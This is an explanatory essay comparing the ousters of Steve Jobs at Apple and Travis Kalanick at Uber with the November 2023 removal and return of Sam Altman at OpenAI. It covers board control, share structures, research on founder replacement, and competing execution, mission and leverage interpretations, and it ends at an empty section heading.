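# Comparing classic technology founder ousters with leadership crises at frontier AI companies

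## How boards remove chief executives, and three cases: Apple, Uber and OpenAI

A founder ouster is the removal of a company's founder from its leadership against the founder's wishes, whether by dismissal, demotion or forced resignation. The technology industry's two usual precedents are Steve Jobs's loss of power at Apple in 1985 and Travis Kalanick's exit from the ride-hailing company Uber in 2017. Since 2023, commentators have used them to interpret leadership crises at frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI models.

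The comparison with Apple dates from 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its co-founder and chief executive, Sam Altman. Late that Friday, the investor Ron Conway likened the decision to the Apple board's treatment of Steve Jobs. The Bloomberg writer Ashlee Vance said OpenAI had acted at the height of its success, as if Apple had removed Jobs after the iPhone's triumph. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, collected these reactions and saw parallels, but noted that Altman, unusually for a founder, owned no share of his company. Altman returned within five days, whereas Jobs was away from Apple for more than a decade.

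### Who chooses a board, and what it can do

A company's board of directors appoints, oversees and can dismiss its chief executive. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, who make decisions by majority vote at a meeting or by written consent. Chief executives often sit on the board as well. The other directors can quickly dismiss a chief executive from the job, but they usually cannot remove that person from the board, which only the shareholders can do. A founder who loses the top job may therefore stay on as a director, as Travis Kalanick did at Uber.

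In private companies, the main shareholders often sign a voting agreement, a contract on how each will vote, to guarantee board seats for particular investors and founders. The main contest over who runs the company can therefore happen when they draft that contract, years before any crisis.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no shareholders. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital, the nonprofit's directors kept control of the whole organization. The board was self-perpetuating, meaning that its members chose their own successors and no shareholders could vote them out. The nonprofit's bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any other director without notice or a formal meeting. A handful of people could therefore dismiss a chief executive and take away his or her board seat at the same time.

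Where shareholders do exist, votes need not match ownership. Many founders hold super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. The ride-hailing company Lyft, for example, went public with one class of stock that carried one vote per share and another that carried 20. If a company with that ratio has 100 shares, and the founder owns five 20-vote shares while the other 95 carry one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 195 votes with only 5% of the company. Shareholders then cannot replace the directors without the founder's agreement.

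Extra votes can strengthen investors too. At Uber in 2017, Kalanick owned about 10% of the stock and had about 16% of the votes, while the venture capital firm Benchmark, an early backer, owned about 13% of the stock and had 20% of the votes.

Many removals are recorded as resignations. Typically, the people who want a chief executive gone show that they have the votes, or can make the job impossible without them, and offer the executive the chance to resign. The company avoids a public fight, and the executive can ask for something in return. Benchmark later told a court that it had held off suing Kalanick or publicly moving to remove him because he had signed a resignation letter with promises attached. Boards also use soft wording for outright dismissals. OpenAI's board announced a "leadership transition" in which Altman would "depart."

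Companies sometimes don't explain a chief executive's departure. On 12 November 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced that its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. The company gave no reason, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Jensen Huang joins list of high-profile founders ousted from their own companies* (Casiano, 2026) listed Huang beside Jobs and Kalanick, but used the word "resignation" in its summary. The word "resigned" in a press release is weak evidence about whether anyone was forced out. It is more useful to know who asked for the departure and what would have followed a refusal.

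### Apple, 1985

Apple's chief executive in 1985 was John Sculley, not Jobs. Jobs had recruited him from the presidency of Pepsi-Cola USA, and an oral history at the Computer History Museum (2012) dates his appointment as president and chief executive to April 1983. Jobs was chairman of the board and the largest shareholder, with 11.3% of the stock, and he also ran the division that made the Macintosh. *The Restructuring of Apple Computer* (Pollack, 1985) noted that Jobs was in a sense Sculley's boss as chairman, but his subordinate as head of a division. *Now, Sculley Goes It Alone At Apple* (Pollack, 1985), published that September, added that Sculley had shared so much authority with Jobs that outsiders could not always tell which of them was running the company.

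*Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs* (Uttal, 1985), a Fortune cover story, is the fullest account from the time. It relies largely on insiders who spoke anonymously, since none of the principals had publicly explained the break, and some of its details come from people close to either Jobs or Sculley.

By that account, the trouble started with sales. Apple's older computer, the Apple II, brought in nearly $1 billion in 1984 and the Macintosh about half as much, yet the Macintosh staff considered themselves the company's elite and got most of the perks. Jobs once addressed the Apple II marketers as members of the "dull and boring product division." His division then sold about 50,000 fewer Macintoshes over the Christmas quarter than the 150,000 it had planned, and averaged only 19,000 a month in the first three months of 1985. Apple's quarterly profit dropped from $46 million to $10 million. The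 division was also months late with a large disk drive that would have made the Macintosh more useful to businesses.

Sculley pressed Jobs to deliver on time. Jobs replied that Sculley did not understand product development, and he began to question Sculley's competence to friends at the company. The directors had been urging Sculley since December to take charge, and they urged him again at a board meeting on 11 April 1985. Sculley answered that he could hardly act as chief executive toward a division manager who was also chairman of the board. The directors then decided that Jobs would give up the Macintosh division, but they set no date.

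Because the resolution set no date, Sculley took it as the start of a phase-out and Jobs took it as a reprieve, according to a source close to both men. Jobs had agreed that Jean-Louis Gassée, the head of Apple France, should join the division as marketing director and eventually succeed him, but he was outraged when Gassée wanted the date of that promotion in writing. In May, Jobs began sounding out directors and executives about removing Sculley. One director told Jobs to stop being childish and said that the board supported Sculley.

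On Thursday 23 May Jobs told his closest aides that Sculley wanted him out, and they proposed calling the directors one by one to win them over. Sculley heard of the plan almost at once and confronted Jobs in front of the executive committee the next morning. The committee spent three hours looking for a future role for Jobs but didn't find one. That afternoon Jobs told his staff in tears that he was resigning, and they talked him out of it. He made a last attempt over the holiday weekend, with a dinner at his house for his aides and Mike Markkula, a director who owned 9% of the stock, but Markkula said little. The following night Sculley called Jobs and told him that the new organization had no operating job for him.

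Apple announced the reorganization on 31 May. Pollack reported that Jobs would remain chairman, with what the company called a "more global role" in products and strategy. Uttal's account describes no formal vote between the two men. The directors made their choice by backing Sculley in April and giving Jobs no support when he lobbied them in May.

Jobs stayed on as chairman through the summer. On Thursday 12 September he told the board that he was starting a new company and offered to resign the chair. The directors asked him to wait a week and raised the possibility that Apple would invest. The mood changed once he named the five Apple employees he was taking with him, whom *Steve Jobs vs. Apple* (Wise, 1985) described as key to the company. Newspapers then reported suggestions that Apple might remove him as chairman. In a letter to Markkula dated 17 September, *I am but 30 and want still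 to contribute and achieve* (Jobs, 1985), he insisted that Apple accept his resignation immediately and make clear that "the decision to resign as Chairman was mine." He also complained that the reorganization had left him with no work to do and no access to routine management reports. According to *It's Final* (Eckhouse, 1985), Apple sent the letter back for rewording because Jobs had not mentioned his seat as a director, and accepted a second version on 19 September.

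The common claim that Apple fired Jobs as chief executive gets his job wrong and is misleading about how he left. Even careful retellings contain errors. Lichtenberg and Ivanova call Jobs "co-CEO" and say he quit as soon as the board sided with Sculley, but he resigned three and a half months after his demotion. A CAFE newsletter on the press coverage of 1985 is more accurate, describing a founder who lost control of his products and then resigned in anger. CAFE and Poynter (2014) both date the resignation to 16 September, a day before the date on his letter. Apple in 1985 still counts as a founder ouster because the company took Jobs's operating role from him against his will in May, leaving him with a title that carried very little authority, which he gave up in September.

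### Uber, 2017

Kalanick, who became Uber's chief executive in December 2010, had much more control over his board. Most of the details come from Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017), which the firm filed when it sued him after his resignation. The complaint gives only Benchmark's side, and the parties settled before any court ruled on its claims. Its description of Uber's board, however, is based on contracts that Benchmark attached.

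Until mid-2016, an agreement among Uber's main shareholders provided for eight directors. Benchmark picked one, the investment firm TPG picked another, and a company tied to the co-founder Garrett Camp picked a third. The chief executive held one seat. The holders of most of the Class B common stock, a group that Kalanick and his allies dominated, filled the remaining four. In June 2016 the shareholders, including Benchmark, approved three more seats that only Kalanick had the right to fill, and he left them empty.

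The scandals began on 19 February 2017, when Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post alleging that her manager had sexually harassed her and that the personnel department had dismissed her complaints. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate its workplace. That month Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, sued Uber over trade secrets. Waymo alleged that an engineer had downloaded 14,000 confidential files before leaving to found a start-up that Uber then bought. A video also came out of Kalanick berating an Uber driver who had complained about falling pay. Kalanick apologized publicly and promised to seek "leadership help" (Fortune, 2017).

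In March the New York Times reported that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to show fake cars, or none, to officials trying to catch its drivers in places that had banned or resisted the service. In early June several publications reported that a senior executive had obtained the medical records of a woman whom an Uber driver had raped in India. Uber dismissed 20 employees over harassment and other conduct. On 13 June it published Holder's recommendations, the first of which was to review Kalanick's responsibilities and give some of them to other people.

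A week later, on 20 June, two venture capitalists delivered a letter to Kalanick at a hotel in Chicago. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduced it in full after a judge unsealed it. The letter came from five investors (Benchmark, First Round Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lowercase Capital and Fidelity Investments), together holding about 40% of Uber's votes and 28% of its stock. They wanted Kalanick to resign "immediately and permanently." They also asked him to give two of his three board seats to independent directors, support a board-led search for a successor, and let Uber hire a proper chief financial officer. They said the company had lacked one for over two years.

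On paper, Kalanick could have refused, because forty percent of the votes is not a majority. Axios' *Uber after Travis* pointed out that he controlled the board as long as Camp and another early colleague, Ryan Graves, stayed on his side. Even if the other directors had voted him out, he, Camp and Graves could in effect have dissolved the board. Axios guessed that he gave way because an ally had changed sides, or because he saw how hard it would be to hire people and raise money after so large a group of investors had publicly declared no confidence in him. The investors also took a risk, since other founders might hesitate to take money from firms that had forced one out.

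Kalanick signed a resignation letter that evening but kept his shares and his votes. Two days later he gave up the board seat reserved for the chief executive and appointed himself to one of the three empty ones, which left him the right to fill the other two. In his letter he had promised that those two would go to independent people acceptable to all but one of the other directors. When Benchmark's side wanted this written into the voting agreement, he replied that he was "not ready to sign."

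Benchmark sued in August, in the Delaware court that hears most big American corporate disputes. It accused Kalanick of fraud, breach of his duties to shareholders and breach of contract. The firm argued that he had won the three seats in 2016 by hiding the problems that later forced him out, and that he now meant to pack the board and return as chief executive. It asked the court to abolish the seats. According to Fortune (2017), Kalanick's lawyers replied that he had turned Benchmark's $12 million investment into more than $7 billion and that the suit was an attempt to "silence and sideline" him.

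Benchmark's lawsuit ended in a deal. In early October, according to Fortune (2017), Uber agreed to give every share one vote and expand its board from 11 directors to 17, which diluted Kalanick's power. He had already filled his two seats by then, and in November he agreed that replacing either director would require the approval of a majority of the board. In exchange, Benchmark suspended its suit so that a large investment by SoftBank could go ahead (Fortune, 2017). Benchmark dropped the case for good in January 2018, after the investment had closed (The Fiscal Times, *Benchmark Capital drops lawsuit against ex-Uber CEO Kalanick*, 2018).

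Kalanick lost his job in a single evening but remained a director for another two and a half years, until the end of 2019. By then he had sold more than $2.5 billion of his shares, according to Fortune's *Former Uber CEO Kalanick to Resign From Company’s Board* (2019).

### OpenAI, November 2023

In the autumn of 2023 the OpenAI nonprofit had six directors. Three were co-founders and executives: Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Three directors had stepped down earlier in the year and nobody had replaced them, so four votes made a majority.

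- Thursday 16 November: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman. The date comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.
- Friday 17 November: Sutskever told Altman on a video call at noon. OpenAI (2023) then announced that Altman would leave both the company and the board, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. The directors took the chairmanship from Brockman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours.
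- Saturday 18 November: The directors began to discuss Altman's return, and whether they would themselves resign to make way for it.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati was planning to rehire him and Brockman, as Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, reported shortly before midnight New York time. The board instead replaced Murati with Shear, who had helped to found the video-streaming site Twitch.
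- Monday 20 November: Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had by now offered Altman and Brockman a research unit of their own, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the removal.
- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, according to Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023). The deal came with what PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) quoted the company as calling "a new initial board."

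Published timelines differ by a day on some of these events. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) dates Microsoft's announcement to the 19th and Shear's appointment to the 20th, while RTÉ dates both to the 20th. Much of this happened around midnight, so the date depended on the time zone. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* dates Murati's tenure from 17 to 19 November and Shear's from 19 to 21 November, or roughly two days each.

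Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November. In messages to staff that day, he and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, said that Taylor would chair a three-member board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. Murati returned to her old job. Of the four directors who had voted for the removal, only D'Angelo kept his seat (Fortune, 2024). The deal did not return Altman or Brockman to the board, but Altman rejoined it in March 2024 after an outside law firm had reviewed the affair.

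The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman had followed the board's own rules, and no shareholder could vote them out, but three of them had left the board by the end of November 2023.

### Five questions

Whether Apple and Uber help to explain an outcome like that depends on five questions.

1. How many shares, and how many votes, does the chief executive hold? Jobs was Apple's largest shareholder and Kalanick had extra votes and board seats, while Altman had no equity in OpenAI.
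2. Who controls the board? Shareholders stood behind the directors of Apple and Uber. A nonprofit or a trust can instead give directors a purpose to serve and no owners to answer to.
3. What can computing suppliers do? These are the companies that provide the chips or cloud capacity an AI developer needs, often while investing in it as well. Kalanick's opponents were venture investors, who had money in Uber but did not run the machines it depended on.
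4. What can the staff do? Some Uber employees petitioned for Kalanick's return and did not get it, whereas OpenAI's staff threatened to leave almost as one and had Altman back a day later.
5. What reasons did the people behind the removal give? Apple's directors had falling sales in front of them and Uber's investors a list of scandals. The OpenAI board wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and left the public to guess about what.

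## Three views of how far the old cases explain the new ones

People who have written about Altman's dismissal disagree about what kind of event it was. On the execution view, it was an ordinary founder ouster that the directors handled badly, so the ousters at Apple and Uber are good guides to it. On the mission view, a board bound to a charitable purpose has a different job from one that answers to shareholders, so precedents from shareholder companies are misleading. On the leverage view, the people who supply a company's money, computing power and labor decide who runs it, regardless of its charter. Several writers draw on more than one of these views.

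### A familiar ouster, badly carried out

Ron Conway made the bluntest comparison with Apple. In a post that Lichtenberg and Ivanova quoted, he called the dismissal a "Board coup" without equal since 1985, and "irresponsible" toward Altman, Brockman and the people building OpenAI's products.

While Conway objected to the decision to remove Altman, specialists in corporate governance mostly objected to how the directors carried it out. Their criticism is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on knowing whether Altman deserved to go. MacLellan (2023) interviewed several of them during the crisis for *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*. Evan Epstein of UC Law San Francisco was astonished that the board's chairman had not known about the decision. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on the boards of more than 25 Silicon Valley companies, thought OpenAI needed a larger board, with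 members experienced in dealing with big partners, employee problems and conflicts of interest. Jo-Ellen Pozner of Santa Clara University said that a Friday afternoon announcement left no time for conversations that might have reassured staff. She thought the directors might have made the right decision but still endangered the mission by carrying it out poorly.

Lawyers at Foley & Lardner listed more failures in LegalTech News. The board had six directors, a small number for a company valued at $86 billion, and none represented investors. Microsoft heard about the dismissal minutes before the public did. The directors also seemed to have disregarded a pending tender offer, in which employees could have sold some of their shares. The lawyers did not know whether the board had consulted anyone beforehand, but they suspected that any advice had been cursory. They argued that experienced advisers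 would have worked out how staff and investors were likely to react and what the board should do next.

Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, also stressed the need for professional, experienced directors. They attributed the firing to OpenAI's "three independent directors," which leaves out Ilya Sutskever's vote. Sutskever worked at the company every day, so the inexperience of outsiders does not explain why he misjudged the staff too.

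The execution view does not require boards to be timid. In *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, Peregrine, Louthian and Elson (2024) reminded directors that the law makes them, not the chief executive, responsible for the business. They wrote that a lack of candor could justify dismissing even a very valuable executive, and that a board that reverses itself mainly under outside pressure will almost always lose credibility. On their account, OpenAI's board may also have made a mistake by giving in.

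### How often boards replace founders

Research on start-ups supports the idea that such removals are ordinary. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) analyzed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. When the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter led their companies' public offerings. In a Stanford talk, *When Founders are Replaced*, Wasserman (2012) put the halfway point at a little over four years and said that boards had initiated 73% of the replacements.

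Wasserman found that success made founders more likely to be replaced. In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), he followed 202 Internet firms using event-history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event changes over time and after other events. A founder's chance of being replaced as CEO rose sharply once the firm finished developing its product, and again with each round of outside financing. He explained in the talk that a fast-growing company can outgrow its founder's skills, while fundraising brings investors onto the board. Seen this way, it's less surprising that Altman lost his job almost a year after ChatGPT's release and ten months after Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment.

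The mechanism doesn't fit OpenAI, however. Investors in an ordinary start-up gain board seats and can use them to install a more experienced manager. OpenAI's investors had no board seats, and they wanted Altman back. Wasserman found that founder removals are common, but that doesn't establish that Altman was removed for the usual reasons.

The effect of replacing a founder is harder to measure, because boards often do it when a business is already in trouble. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) studied 11,929 venture-backed firms founded between 1995 and 2008 and found that about 15% had replaced at least one founder. That is far below Wasserman's figures, probably in part because the sample includes firms that closed before replacement could become an issue.

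In the raw data, firms that had replaced a founder did worse. Ewens and Marx therefore looked for something that affected the odds of replacement but didn't depend on a firm's health. They chose state rules on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from leaving to join a competitor. Where courts enforce these agreements strictly, experienced executives find it harder to change firms, so investors have fewer candidates to replace a founder. Fourteen states changed their rules during the period. Founders lost their positions less often after states tightened the rules and more often after states loosened them.

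When Ewens and Marx used these changes to isolate the effect of replacement, the result reversed. In one set of estimates from their *Internet Appendix of “Founder Replacement and Startup Performance”*, firms that replaced a founder were about 6 percentage points less likely to go public or attract a good acquisition offer in the raw comparison, but 42 points more likely in the corrected one. The corrected estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 11 to 73 points. It also assumes that non-compete rules affect a start-up's fortunes only through founder replacement, although the same rules affect whom else it can hire. However, Ewens and Marx found no clear direct link between the rule changes and the number of public offerings and acquisitions in a state.

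Replacing a founder seemed to help more when the founder left altogether. Of the replaced founders Ewens and Marx could trace through LinkedIn profiles, 38% had stayed on, as Jobs did when he remained Apple's chairman for one summer.

Other studies are less encouraging for boards. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen and Thompson, 2015) examined 4,172 Danish start-ups and found that those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster. Danny Kim, a management professor, advised investors in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton not to treat firing a founder as an "automatic lever," because founders often have the authority to change a company from within. *The throne vs. the kingdom* (Wasserman, 2016) found among 6,130 American start-ups that companies were worth significantly less when the founder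 still controlled the board, was still chief executive, or both. That might mean that founders hold companies back, or equally that they give up control in exchange for the money that makes a company valuable.

The study most relevant to OpenAI's staff revolt is *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), which uses US Census employment records. It pays particular attention to founders who died prematurely, since such departures have little to do with how the business is doing. Founder departures significantly increased employee turnover, and the effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups. This supports the execution view, because a well-advised board could have anticipated trouble. But higher turnover is much less extreme than nearly the whole staff signing an ultimatum.

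These samples offer little evidence about a founder in Altman's position, because he had no equity. Haveman and Khaire (2004) noted that founders often control all or most of an organization's assets, so ownership and management are less separate than in other firms.

### A board with a different job

Doubts about the Apple parallel appeared within a day. Lichtenberg and Ivanova wrote that if idealistic nonprofit directors had removed Altman for straying from the mission, OpenAI's story would be "altogether stranger" than Apple's.

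Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), specialists in tax and nonprofit law, developed that thought in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. They complained that the press had concentrated on "the wrong actor" and that the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, "rather than Altman, should have been the star of the show." Investors and employees with a stake in the main for-profit entity had signed an agreement that put that entity under the nonprofit's board and purposes. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit in light of those purposes, and they couldn't carry out those duties unless they could supervise the chief executive. They seemed worried that they were losing that ability. If so, the lawyers concluded, the directors who removed Altman were acting responsibly.

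The argument depends heavily on that condition, but Helen Toner's public explanations are consistent with it. In December 2023, she said the aim was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission," according to Fortune (2023). She also said the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. The following May, Fortune reported, she described a pattern of dishonest behavior by Altman and rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the three outside directors who voted for the removal, had no financial interest in the for-profit business. Aprill and her colleagues thought this independence made it more credible that the board was doing its job.

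Still, Peregrine and his co-authors pointed out that any board may dismiss an executive it believes is misleading it. The mission view shows that OpenAI's board had a different job only if a charity's directors should weigh the harm a dismissal could do differently. The employees' open letter said the board had told OpenAI's leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with" its mission. Few directors answerable to shareholders could defend that position. The Foley lawyers in LegalTech News doubted that even OpenAI's directors could lawfully favor "all of humanity" to the exclusion of investors and employees. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson considered it an open question.

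The mission view also changes how we read the staff's protest. Aprill and her co-authors thought the letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to profit from a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. Chan Loui made the point again in an interview, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. She said employees who had started at the nonprofit had moved to the for-profit side, which left few people to stand up for the nonprofit. The signatories did have a financial interest, but that doesn't establish how many of them signed because of it.

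Ben & Jerry's may be a better precedent than Apple. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) identified only three companies that have raised money from investors and then let self-appointed guardians of a mission override those investors in a sharp conflict: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission," while Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

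Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent directors settled their conflicts in private for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, and several US states sold their Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and set back their own cause. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where investors nearly lost everything, most of the directors who had fired Altman gave up their seats, and researchers with a reputation for caring about safety later left to start rival companies.

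Fried and Reiter share the mission view's premise that these boards are different, but reach a much gloomier conclusion. Their evidence is thin, as they partly acknowledge. It consists of two failures in three companies, one of them after twenty quiet years. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. Ben & Jerry's is a precedent for a clash between a mission board and investors, not for a founder ouster. When it lost a chief executive, David Stever, it accused its parent company of dismissing him for supporting Ben & Jerry's political activism, according to Fortune (2026).

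### Power outside the boardroom

The leverage view starts from the suspicion that OpenAI was under too much pressure to make money from its technology. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University, one of the academics who spoke to MacLellan in 2023, thought the pressure was perhaps too great, though he found the nonprofit structure sensible.

Its fullest statement is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting more. Each small shareholder knows that one person's decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for the pollution and sell. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the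 dirtier strategy before a bidder turns up. A founder who wants to prevent this can take power from the shareholders, for example by giving it to a foundation-style board.

OpenAI and Anthropic had done something similar, and the chapter raises the question of whether they were "solving for the wrong variable." Both companies limited the influence of profit-seeking shareholders but gave equity to employees and computing suppliers, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders." They want profit as much as shareholders do, and they can also cripple the business by leaving. While Altman was out, investors were withdrawing from a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. When the sale took place in February 2024, it valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

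Start-ups hand out equity because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so the problem is hard to avoid. The chapter considers tying employees' shares to safety goals as one remedy, but safety is difficult to measure and some harms may take decades to appear. It also considers raising money through bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, but there may be few buyers.

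Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School had reached a related conclusion within weeks of the crisis, writing in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive." According to Matteo Gatti's review for Jotwell (2024), Tallarita argues that Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI but could offer jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and so in effect buy the company without paying its shareholders. In Tallarita's view, tighter rules would not have solved this, because a company that truly bound itself to forgo profit would raise less money than rivals that left the matter vague.

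Tallarita still thought boards could improve, and he recommended directors with more varied viewpoints who would put in more time and argue more. But he doubted that any board could be relied on to switch off an AI system that had become uncontrollable. Board Agenda (2023) quoted his view that corporate governance cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks." The law professors Fan and Nguyen have proposed a middle course, amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. The committee would have legal backing, but if the leverage view is right, staff and suppliers would probably press it just as hard.

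The leverage view also fits the older case of Uber well, since Kalanick had the legal means to resist but gave way to investors whose confidence the company needed. Its weakness is that once a board has lost, one can always point to whoever had the power to beat it. The view is less useful for predicting the outcome when investors, suppliers and staff want different things. The Harvard chapter also describes its own account of events inside OpenAI as speculation.

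### Famous cases and forgotten ones

All of these arguments rely on a handful of cases that people remember partly because of how they ended. Ewens and Marx's data alone include 1,999 founder replacements, hardly any of which come up in debates about OpenAI. The Foley lawyers noted that many executive ousters never become public. If a founder leaves without a fight and the company grows under someone else, people have little reason to bring it up thirty years later. A spectacular failure or a triumphant return makes a better story, so a person who picks precedents from memory will probably overestimate how often boards regret removing a founder.

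This selection problem has two parts. Boards choose which founders to remove, often in companies that are already struggling or growing unusually fast, and the public then remembers only some of those removals. Ewens and Marx compared state laws to try to correct for the boards' choices, but nobody has corrected for which removals the public remembers.

Jobs is the clearest example. Ashlee Vance's comparison with firing Jobs after the iPhone relies on a product that Apple released 22 years after his demotion. The directors in 1985 knew that the Macintosh division was struggling and could not have known about the iPhone. Anyone who concludes from his later success that they blundered must also assume that he would have achieved as much if he had stayed.

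Erthal (2026) disputed that assumption in *Comparing Jensen to Steve Jobs is Stupid*, a blog post of 13 November that treated Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia as an ouster. At NeXT, the computer company Jobs founded after Apple, he spent enormous sums on a workstation that few people bought, and his co-founders all left. Erthal says Jobs became a better collaborator only after mass layoffs and a switch to software, and returned to Apple a different person. Erthal thinks Apple would most likely not exist today without Jobs's fall. That claim is as hard to test as the opposite one, that Apple wasted twelve years, because both rely on hindsight.

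The other two views have the same problem. Fried and Reiter's main example became well known only when the arrangement broke down after two decades. The Harvard chapter used the crisis at OpenAI to argue that superstakeholders are decisive, so that crisis can't also be an independent test of the idea.

### Where the views part

None of these writers went through the five questions about shares, control, suppliers, staff and reasons one by one, but their arguments imply answers.

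| Question | Execution view | Mission view | Leverage view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's shares and votes | Without them, a prepared board should be able to remove the chief executive easily | They matter little, because the directors answer to a purpose and not to shareholders | They matter less than the support of investors, suppliers and staff |
| Control of the board | Experience and preparation matter more than whether the company is a charity | Directors may remove someone whom investors want to keep, even at great cost | Legal control lasts until the directors threaten other people's profits |
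| Computing suppliers | Important partners, whom the board should win over before it acts | A source of pressure that directors should resist if the purpose requires it | Often decisive, above all if they own a stake and can hire the staff |
| Staff | Likely to be upset, but a good plan can limit departures | Their protest is weak evidence against the board if they hold equity | Often decisive where skills are scarce and much of the pay is in shares |
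| Reasons for removal | A clear, documented case could change the outcome | They should concern the purpose, or the board's ability to supervise, even when business is good | They rarely change the outcome |

The views differ most on what better preparation could have achieved. Holders of the execution view think a board with a documented case, a willing successor and a well-briefed Microsoft might have won, while holders of the leverage view think it would have lost anyway, perhaps more slowly. The events of November 2023 can't settle this, because the directors were badly prepared and also faced unusually powerful opponents. A fair test would need a case where a well-prepared board faced a united staff, or where a badly prepared board faced employees who had nowhere else to go.

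The mission view differs from the other two on what counts as failure. If the directors' duty was to the charity's purpose, Altman's return does not prove that they were wrong to remove him. People who hold this view can still accept nearly all of the leverage view's account of what happened. Aprill and her colleagues themselves expected that protecting the charity would be "a heroic task" against such strong financial incentives, and they wanted a government authority to keep watch.

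Another dispute is about which way mission boards are likely to err. Fried and Reiter write that critics usually expect such directors to do too little because they will yield to commercial pressure, and warn that they may also do too much. OpenAI's board gave evidence for both concerns in under a week, when it took a step that could have destroyed the company and then backed down.

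## Does a chief executive without a large shareholding fall more easily?

Unlike Steve Jobs, Sam Altman had no shares to defend himself with. Whether that explains his fall depends on how a shareholding affects a founder in trouble. Shares usually carry votes, which help a founder resist. But they also tie the founder's wealth to the company, so a founder with a large holding has a reason to give in rather than lose money in a damaging fight. A founder who loses the job also normally keeps the shares and whatever influence comes with them.

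### What shares did for Jobs and Kalanick

Jobs owned 11.3% of Apple, more than anyone else, when he lost the Macintosh division in May 1985. His votes were of little use to him because the directors decided who ran the division. Replacing them at a shareholders' meeting would have taken more than half of the votes, and even with Mike Markkula's 9% on his side, he would have had only about a fifth of the stock. If a public fight had lowered Apple's value, Jobs would also have lost more money than any other shareholder. His stake didn't get him any real work after his demotion either.

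Kalanick had about 16% of Uber's votes, but his main defense was his contractual right to fill three of its 11 board seats. He still resigned within hours of receiving the investors' letter. If Axios was right that he worried about raising money and hiring people, his stake probably made him more willing to resign, since his shares would have been worth much less if Uber could do neither.

That right was more useful to him after he left the job, because it forced his opponents to bargain with him for months over the voting rules. Jobs had owned a slightly larger part of his company but left with no comparable power over it.

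### Wealth without votes at OpenAI

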